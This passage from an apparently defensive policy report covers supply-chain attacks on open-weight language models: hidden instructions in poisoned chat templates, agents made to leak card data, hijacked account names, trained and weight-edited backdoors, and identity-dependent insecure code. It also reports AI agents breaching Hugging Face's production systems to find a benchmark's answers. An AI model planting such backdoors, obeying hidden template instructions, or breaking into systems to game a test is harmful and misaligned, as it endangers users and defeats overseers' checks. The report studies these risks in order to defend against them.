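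Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face created, contains no such instructions. The file starts with a plain list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Software that reads the file copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. Blizine (2026) describes safetensors as the de facto standard on Hugging Face.

Safetensors protects the computer from the weight file, but someone who can replace the file can still change the weights. The weights can also contain hidden malware. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) cites research that hid it in the least significant digits of a model's weights while the model kept working normally. Such malware does nothing until another program extracts it, much as the XZ backdoor stayed in fake test files until a script unpacked it.

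The format has no effect on the other files in the download, some of which are programs. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository posing as OpenAI's spread malware that steals passwords and other secrets. Its loader, the script people run to start a model, fetched the malware from an outside server. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), drawing on research by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the loader had disabled its check of the server's identity. HiddenLayer also found links to a campaign that used look-alike names on npm, an index of JavaScript software, so the same people may be behind both.

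Even a configuration file can be dangerous if the software that reads it has a flaw. Rankiteo lists a critical flaw from 2026 in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, that let a malicious configuration file run code. Attackers can also target the tokenizer, which turns the numbers a model outputs back into text. Someone who edits the tokenizer's table can make one word come out as another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include tokenizer tampering among the risks of model packaging.

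In May 2026, HiddenLayer demonstrated a file-tampering attack that worked on models in safetensors and two other popular formats. According to Blizine, the attack affects only models run on users' own machines, because it depends on changing local files. Those include models that governments run themselves for the sake of autonomy.

### Chat templates

The chat template turns a conversation into text for the model and marks which words came from the user, which came from the model and which are the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The inference engine runs the template at every request to assemble this text.

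Most templates use Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. Developers need these features to support tools or to switch a model's reasoning on and off. But a condition can also check the user's message for a certain phrase and add an instruction the user never sees if the phrase is there. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, the template puts the hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt, where models have learned to treat text as authoritative. When the phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

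Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, the four language model families that national projects most often build on. They ran each model with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger, which was an ordinary request for a precise answer. They asked 500 questions in each of the four conditions.

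The models answered 90% of factual questions correctly on average with the original template and no trigger, but only 15% with the altered template and the trigger. Either the trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

The wrong answers were easy to believe. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, the model with the hidden instruction replied as fluently as usual that he had wanted his son to be a doctor. The correct answer is a priest. An official who reads errors like this in a briefing has no reason to suspect the software.

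In another test, the hidden instruction was to put an attacker's web address into the answer. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when the model had to conceal it in a comment, and 67% when the model had to encode it. The address never appeared without the trigger.

Changing the inference engine made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rates differed by less than five percent on average. This is to be expected, because each engine runs the template it finds before it runs the model.

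### Templates in models that can act

The damage can be greater when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues gave a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B to a web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as normal. In a similar demonstration, a coding agent added a link to an attacker's script to the web application it was building and didn't mention the link when it explained its changes.

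Those demonstrations had a handful of runs each. The attack was less reliable on two standard sets of agent tasks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, did not refuse the hidden instruction. In most of the failed attacks, it focused on the user's task or ran out of room before it finished thinking. In every successful attack, its written reasoning openly acknowledged the hidden instruction, so a ministry that kept those records and read some of them might have caught the attack, at least with this model.

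The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered. One defence reduced the success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks, so nobody would use it. The other defences had almost no effect because they are designed to contain hostile text in documents and web pages, and this attack's instruction comes from the template.

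Fogel and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to attack, though they don't claim to have shown causation. If the pattern holds, a ministry that upgrades to a model that follows instructions better but keeps a poisoned template will make the attack more reliable.

### What would catch a bad template?

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, which scans files for known malware, unsafe pickle loading instructions and other known weaknesses. They report that none of the scans raised a warning, and as evidence they published a screenshot of one completed scan, for a model from Microsoft's Phi family. They then removed the uploads. The scanners were not built to judge what a template's text would lead a model to do.

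Running the template in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, doesn't help much either. A sandbox is a good defense against templates that run arbitrary code, which an earlier flaw in one engine's software allowed. The templates in these tests only assembled text, which a sandbox has to allow because that is what templates are for.

Comparing the template with the one in the original developer's repository works better. The attack added fewer than ten lines to files that can run to hundreds, so a person skimming a template might miss them, but a line-by-line comparison shows every addition. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. They doubt it would work across a whole hub, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and every change would set off an alarm. A ministry with one assistant would have few enough alarms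 to check the reason for each difference.

A hub could instead scan for the typical structure of a malicious template. The researchers say this would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they concede that an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the pattern.

People could also read the templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models that stores the template and the weights together. Those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At 20 minutes each, one reviewer could read them all in about six months, and Hugging Face could then warn users about any template that nobody had reviewed. Before publication, Fogel and colleagues shared their findings with Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper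 was written.

### Copies from strangers and abandoned names

Large developers usually publish their weights at full precision and leave the quantising to others, so the file a ministry runs may well come from a volunteer. Most of these volunteers are presumably honest, but a dishonest one can alter the weights, tokenizer and template together, in a single large file that few people ever inspect. A high download count doesn't show that the file is safe, though users tend to treat it as a sign of safety.

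A ministry that chooses a trustworthy publisher can still end up with a stranger's files. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that after a publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the new files. Unit 42 showed that it could use this method to run its own code through the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

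This is harder to notice than a look-alike name, because the address is correct. National projects may be particularly exposed. A university group might publish a fine-tune for a less common language, lose its funding and close its account, while ministries keep using scripts that contain the old address.

Users can guard against someone taking over an account name by requesting an exact version of the files. The security blog infosecge, writing about the malware that posed as an OpenAI model, recommends pinning, which means recording the hash of an approved file or version and refusing anything that doesn't match. It also suggests that organisations keep an internal list of approved hashes. Pinning works because the account's new owner can't make different files produce the old hash.

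### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker inside the hub could compromise files without using a stolen name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that an AI agent system got into part of the company's production systems earlier that month, carrying out many thousands of steps without a person directing each one.

The attack began with a dataset uploaded to Hugging Face, which runs programs to process the datasets people upload. The dataset exploited two weaknesses, one involving a loading script and the other a template planted in a configuration file, to run code on the company's machines. The same kinds of small file also endanger the hub's users. The agents then took cloud credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets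 and to several credentials that its services used.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they were trying to solve ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks on known security flaws. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the test's answers.

OpenAI said in a preliminary statement that the models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed the breach more precisely and found that the models had reached an internal database belonging to the dataset service, while network restrictions had kept them out of the hub's main database. The internal database held five datasets that appeared related to the test.

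The company wrote that it had found "no evidence" of the agents "tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It was more definite about its own container images and published packages, which it said were "verified clean".

The difference in wording matters because of how Hugging Face investigated. Its disclosure describes using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but not comparing the model files on the hub with earlier copies. The conclusion about models therefore seems to rest mainly on finding no sign in the log that they were tampered with, which is good evidence only if the log is complete.

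Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. A commentator's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the agents had obtained write permissions and reached a few source code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped, but the summary rightly cautions that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, says OpenAI also reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

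Tampering is unlikely in this case because the agents were only looking for test answers, but a saboteur with the same access would have had a reason to alter the models.

Outsiders can partly check whether the agents changed any models. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. Anyone who downloaded a model before July 11 can compare its hash with that of the copy now on the hub. Many organisations must hold older copies of Llama and Qwen, so people would probably find a change to either if they looked. The only older copy of an obscure fine-tune may be on the fine-tuner's disk.

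The investigation also gave Hugging Face a reason to value open weights. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

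### What the ministry can close off

The hypothetical ministry can take four precautions with the quantised fine-tune it chose. It can accept weights only in formats that hold only data, such as safetensors, and pin the hashes of the files it has approved. It can also load the model in a sandbox with no outside connection and no access to other files, and it can download the fine-tuner's full-precision weights and quantise them itself.

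| Route | Safe format | Pinned hashes | Sandboxed loading | Own quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Closed | Later changes only | Limits the damage | Open |
| Malicious loading script | Open | Later changes only | Limits the damage | Open |
| Template altered by whoever quantised the model | Open | Later changes only | Open | Closed |
| Weights altered by whoever quantised the model | Open | Later changes only | Open | Closed |
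| Abandoned account name | Open | Closed if pinned beforehand | Open | Open |
| Files replaced during a breach of the hub | Open | Closed if pinned beforehand | Open | Open |

Because a hash can't reveal earlier tampering, staff should inspect the files before they record the hashes, and repeat the inspection for every update.

If the ministry makes its own quantised copy, it removes one stranger from the supply chain but still depends on the fine-tuner, who may also have changed the template. Its staff can compare that template with the base developer's and ask about any differences they can't explain. They could also write their own template and include some safety rules. When Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-minded template with a similar system prompt, models refused 12.5% more malicious requests on average and still answered all the harmless ones.

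## Can a backdoor be trained into the weights and survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have trained backdoors into model weights many times, and some have survived later fine-tuning. How well a backdoor survives depends heavily on how the attacker made it. Most experiments used models far smaller than the largest open-weight models.

### How a model learns to hide something

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wanted answers. A language model's loss on a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

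An attacker who wants a backdoor trains on two kinds of example. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write the total loss as a sum:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + L_trigger(θ)

θ stands for all the weights. L_clean is the average loss on clean examples, which pair an ordinary prompt with an ordinary answer. L_trigger is the average loss on prompts that contain the trigger, each paired with the answer the attacker wants. To make the sum small, the model has to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears and answer normally otherwise.

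An ordinary test measures roughly L_clean alone, because testers don't know the trigger and so don't include it in the questions. The attacker has trained the model to do well on L_clean, so the backdoor barely changes the model's score.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed early on, in *BadNets*, that a backdoor can be trained into an image-recognition network. They trained one network to misread a handwritten digit as the next digit up whenever a small pattern appeared in the corner. It misread more than 99% of the marked digits as intended. On unmarked digits its error rate was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer comparing these test scores would not have detected the backdoor.

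BadNets reports an experiment in which a backdoored network that recognised American road signs was retrained on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from an American base without the backdoor. When the trigger was on the sign, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form. The retraining had changed only the network's final layers, and some neurons in an earlier layer still responded only to the trigger.

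*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examined whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), by Huang, Puri and colleagues, some backdoors persisted through fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it). The adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The *Sleeper Agents* researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so their results show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that any released model had one.

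### 250 documents

The attackers in those experiments controlled the training. Someone who can only put pages on the web has much less influence over it, and researchers long assumed that they would have to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, that would mean an enormous number of pages.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase.

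A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

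Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text didn't dilute the effect of the poisoned examples. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor.

But this backdoor only produced gibberish. That could be a nuisance for a ministry, but staff would notice it at once, unlike a subtle security hole in code. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing flawed code, which earlier work found harder to plant. It also notes that an attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, which may be harder than writing them.

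Souly and colleagues tested these models straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a useful assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Their largest training set held 260 billion tokens. The first Apertus models were trained on nearly 60 times as many, so it is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor them.

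### Poisoned fine-tunes

A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining set, and a stranger may have assembled it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

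*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for implanting a backdoor at about 50 poisoned examples. The threshold was the same for models with one and eight billion parameters, and for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The reply in each poisoned example was only the word "Sure", so a ministry that screened the data for dangerous text would have found nothing to remove. Some of the resulting models nonetheless gave harmful answers to new unsafe questions when the trigger appeared. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

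Not every attempt to plant a backdoor works. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier backdoor in models that operate a computer. In models of one to four billion parameters, training a small adapter could not plant the backdoor effectively, so the researchers had to retrain all the weights. In the larger models, the bad behaviour then tended to spread beyond the trigger, which would make it easier to notice.

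*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where mixing clean data with poisoned data strengthened the poison's effect, so a ministry's own clean data may not weaken any poison mixed in with it.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users and fine-tuned the second copy on the mixture, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because equally long training on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

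The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asked it only to satisfy the grader. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, slightly more than the original model's 4.3%. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so an evaluator using normal prompts would have seen no change.

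Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which makes up far more of the text than one name. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so only the name is left. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present is

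share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values the paper uses for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%.

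That is close to the German result, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect and offer the model only as a hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't explain why a smaller language model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

The backdoor also forms only if the clean data resembles the poison. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. This creates a risk for a ministry that buys part of its fine-tuning data, because its own data will often cover the same kind of task as the purchased data. If staff check the purchase by training a trial model on it alone, they may find nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by adding their own documents. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be a better check.

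Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two models, with four and eight billion parameters, and almost always trained adapters. They built the poisoned data themselves and didn't test pretraining.

### Editing the weights directly

Someone who can replace a model's files can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The search for those parameters took five and a half minutes. The edited model produced a chosen word when the trigger appeared. On eight ordinary prompts, it ranked the same next token first as the original model at every position checked.

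A test of eight prompts is very small, and Phi-2 was the most successful case. The paper covers 18 models, and the first round of edits produced the chosen word in eight of them. Larger edits worked in two more, including OpenAI's 21-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and different triggers worked in a small Gemma model. The only run on the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters, failed.

A single word can't do much damage, so Tanveer also tried to make ten of the models produce text formatted as a tool request. Three produced it exactly, and Phi-2 was not one of them. Some edits also obviously harmed the models. One left Phi-4-mini so bad at predicting ordinary text that any user would have noticed.

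Quantising may remove some of these edits. After simulated four-bit rounding, no model with a recorded result had a working backdoor, though only three of the six models tested had one beforehand. A ministry shouldn't rely on this, because the simulation didn't use the formats people download and an attacker could design an edit to survive rounding.

### What happens when a state fine-tunes a foreign base?

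If the ministry's base model already contains a backdoor, fine-tuning on the ministry's own clean data will probably weaken a crude one and may erase it. But it may do almost nothing to a backdoor that the attacker designed to survive fine-tuning.

Cui and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They planted a backdoor that made small models refuse to answer when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned the models twice, as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted and then on programming and mathematics. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that still set off the backdoor at each stage.

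| Type of backdoor | Model | At release | After the same task | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from poisoned data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, from poisoned data | Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Direct weight edit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Direct weight edit | Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Designed to last | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
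| Designed to last | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary backdoor nearly vanished from both models, although in an even smaller model it worked 70% of the time after the first round. The direct edits worked only about half the time to begin with, but fine-tuning hardly affected them. They used an older method than Tanveer's, and Tanveer did not test fine-tuning.

Each training step moves the weights in a direction that improves the model's answers. To make a backdoor durable, Cui and colleagues looked for triggers for which the same direction also strengthens the backdoor. A user who trains the model to do its normal job better then unknowingly maintains the backdoor.

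Fine-tuning on new tasks can make a model forget old ones, so developers often mix in examples of the old tasks. This precaution can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left those examples out of the second round of training for the Qwen model, the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the original task also fell, to 81%. With the examples included, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. It also worked every time when they froze part of the model during fine-tuning. A ministry short of computing power may well train only an adapter and leave the base weights unchanged, and the frozen-model result suggests that this is a poor way to remove anything hidden in them.

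The ministry's own tests probably wouldn't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that leaks the operator's system prompt when the input has a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. That model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

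Further pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean data. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. They had too few cases to explain the difference.

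Fine-tuning can also change what a backdoor does without removing its trigger. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent that could delete files, send email and transfer money. They then fine-tuned the model to learn a second trigger and action, as a defender might do in the hope of overwriting the first. In 19 of 115 experiments, the old trigger survived but set off the new action. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 and partly in 10. They report that fine-tuning erased about 56% of the backdoors, but those counts leave 71 of 115, or about 62%. On either figure, more than a third survived in some form. When the researchers planted several backdoors together, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them.

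This was a deliberate defence, so a ministry can't use the percentages to predict the effect of ordinary adaptation. The experiments are more useful for considering which triggers a ministry might remove by accident. Huang and colleagues used triggers such as the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. They later trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger was present, and the harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and almost disappeared in the other three.

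A ministry that fine-tunes a model on thousands of Arabic documents would probably disrupt a backdoor that any Arabic request sets off, because its data would pair the trigger with normal answers. The same data would not provide this protection against a trigger absent from it, such as an obscure phrase or another agency's address range.

### How far the evidence reaches

Cui and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues' had eight billion. Their results are fairly close to the case of a ministry running a small model on its own hardware, but far from that of Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many parameters as the eight-billion-parameter model.

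The evidence is mixed on whether a larger model helps the attacker. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the ordinary backdoor lasted best in the smallest of three models, all of them tiny. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors weren't planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, though they also cite a study in which gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived post-training in models of up to seven billion parameters.

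Size may matter less than who the attacker is. Before release, a dishonest base developer could fine-tune its model on likely tasks and check whether the backdoor lasts. Someone who plants pages on the web can't run this test on the finished model, and their backdoor has to survive the developer's post-training as well as the ministry's fine-tuning. The durable backdoors in these experiments are therefore a better guide to what a hostile developer could do than to what an outsider could.

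Governments could help fill the gap. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's pretraining halfway through because the model comes with its training code and checkpoints. Apertus does too, so a public research institute could plant a harmless backdoor in a private copy of the larger Apertus model, fine-tune it on the kind of documents a ministry uses, and measure how much of the backdoor remains.

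## Have backdoors been found in the open-weight models now in use?

None of the main public investigations has proved that a widely used open-weight model contains a backdoor. Three studies report that Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions certain clients or topics. In a fourth investigation, a company found a Chinese model trying to upload data to a server in Beijing. Some of these results are worrying, but nobody outside the developers knows what caused them.

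Proving a backdoor would require a specific trigger, a harmful effect that others can reproduce with that trigger, and evidence that somebody planted the behaviour. Two other problems are easy to mistake for a backdoor. A weakness is a flaw that nobody had to plant and that any attacker can exploit, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. Identity-dependent behaviour is a change in a model's output depending on who the user seems to be. A backdoor could cause it, but so could an accident of training.

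### Worse code for certain clients

The security company CrowdStrike published the first of the coding studies, a test of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in November 2025. R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it didn't (Luria 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). When CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

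The Uyghur app is a striking example, but one example can't show how often this happens. The Tibet result is a difference of about eight percentage points, so most of the code for Tibetan clients was no worse than usual. Backdoors that researchers have planted, such as the one in BadNets, tend to work far more reliably.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that does a lot of government work, ran a larger comparison in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials in which four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, produced about 460,000 lines of code. In the main comparison, Booz Allen asked for the same software with and without a phrase saying it was for a US government agency. It also asked the models to build tools for US agencies working on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, and counted the refusals.

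| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government client | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +5% or +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% or +20% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder accounts for most of the increase in vulnerable code for the US government that Booz Allen's summary attributes to "Chinese LLMs". Vulnerability scores rose by 20% for one of MiniMax and DeepSeek and by 5% for the other, while Kimi's didn't change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi also had the lowest score of the five models, including the American one.

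Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof that code flaws are intentionally introduced", and says in its technical appendix that the models did not generate backdoors.

According to the appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. That is about 200 scored runs per model, spread over several tasks and up to 27 descriptions of the client. Booz Allen repeated its tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure may be based on a few dozen programs or fewer. The company doesn't state a margin of error.

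The grading is hard to check as well. Booz Allen scored the code on its own test platform using what it calls multiple independent methods, but doesn't explain how it combined them into one score. If the score started low, a few extra flaws could have doubled it, so a 130% rise doesn't mean that 130% more programs were unsafe.

The comparison in the table also lacks an important control. Booz Allen wrote prompts for a Chinese central government agency, a football fan club and a restaurant, among others. But the published chart compares the US agency prompt only with one that names no client. If Qwen3-Coder's code also got worse for a Chinese agency, the cause would have more to do with government work than with the United States.

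For *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen wrote versions of its sensitive tasks that involved Russia instead of China, to test whether the models would refuse all US government work. The report's appendix says every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", but the report's chart shows DeepSeek refusing only 8% of the China-related tasks. The appendix also says the pattern held for all five companies, which would include Anthropic, whose model refused 2%. The models probably do refuse some China-related tasks selectively, but the appendix overstates how consistently they do it.

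Booz Allen sells AI evaluation, and it recommends in its report that Washington block Chinese models and invest in evaluating them. This commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Where the 19% comes from

Hirundo, the company behind Luria's post, ran a narrower and better controlled test in October 2026. The company evaluates open-weight models for customers and publishes modified versions of them. For the test, it repeatedly asked a small, 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Between runs, Hirundo changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the client.

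Hirundo had the model build 190 apps for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese defence contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 were neutral cases, with either no client or a football fan club as the client. Hirundo then attacked the apps with BaxBench, a public set of attacks from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

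According to the anoni.net community (2026), in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the attacks worked on 70% of the apps for the American contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. The difference is 11 percentage points. Hirundo's headline figure compares the two rates by division instead:

70 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.19

An app for the American contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. That increase is relative to the 112 apps out of 190 that would have been hackable anyway, so it amounts to about 21 more hackable apps, or roughly one in nine of the total.

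The gap is probably real, as Hirundo's own statistical tests also found, but it could be very small. With 190 apps on each side, a standard calculation gives a range of about 1 to 21 percentage points for the true gap.

Hirundo also reports that nearly half of the apps written for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for the neutral client. When the prompt also told the model to write secure code, 74% of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% for the neutral client. That comparison used only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for the neutral client.

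This design is better in some ways than Booz Allen's. Comparing two defence contractors keeps the type of organisation the same and changes only the country. An attack also either works or fails, so nobody has to judge how bad the code looks.

But the three gaps measure different things. One compares the American contractor with a Chinese one, while the other two compare a client with the neutral client, and the Hong Kong result counts leaks instead of successful attacks. With this many possible comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. Hirundo also chose the task because it produced the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, and it chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. So the results can't show how Qwen3-Coder treats a typical client on a typical task.

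Luria writes that the study proves the vulnerability is in the model's weights. Hirundo ran its own copy of the model, which rules out interference by a remote service, and a ministry that does the same can expect the same behaviour. But finding the behaviour in the weights doesn't show how it got there, because accidents of training end up in the weights too. Luria calls the two earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than Booz Allen did. According to anoni.net, Hirundo says in the appendix to its post that it cannot tell from the study whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

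As of November 1, 2026, anoni.net had found no outside replication of Hirundo's results and no response from the Qwen team.

### Intent, censorship or chance?

With so few programs and no stated margin of error, chance could easily explain some of these numbers. A change of 5% or 20% in Booz Allen's score, or Claude's 18% improvement, might not appear again if someone repeated the test.

That explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen and Hirundo used different tasks and scoring methods, but both found that its code was less secure for an American client. Their figures, 130% and 19%, differ so much partly because the companies measured different things. Booz Allen's figure is the change in a score for flaws relative to code written for no named client. Hirundo's is the change in the share of apps that an attack could break relative to apps written for a Chinese client.

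A side effect of censorship training is a better candidate. Chinese rules require public AI services to avoid content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and developers train their models to comply. The censorship remains in the downloaded weights. Interpretic AI, another company that publishes modified models, put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and a second language model judged 98 of the answers censored. Interpretic AI doesn't say on its model page which model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of them.

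This censorship is deliberate, but "backdoor" is a poor word for it, because Chinese law openly requires it and anyone can find it by asking about Tiananmen Square. It might also affect code. A model that has learned to hold back on certain subjects might agree to a coding request that touches on one of them and then write bad code.

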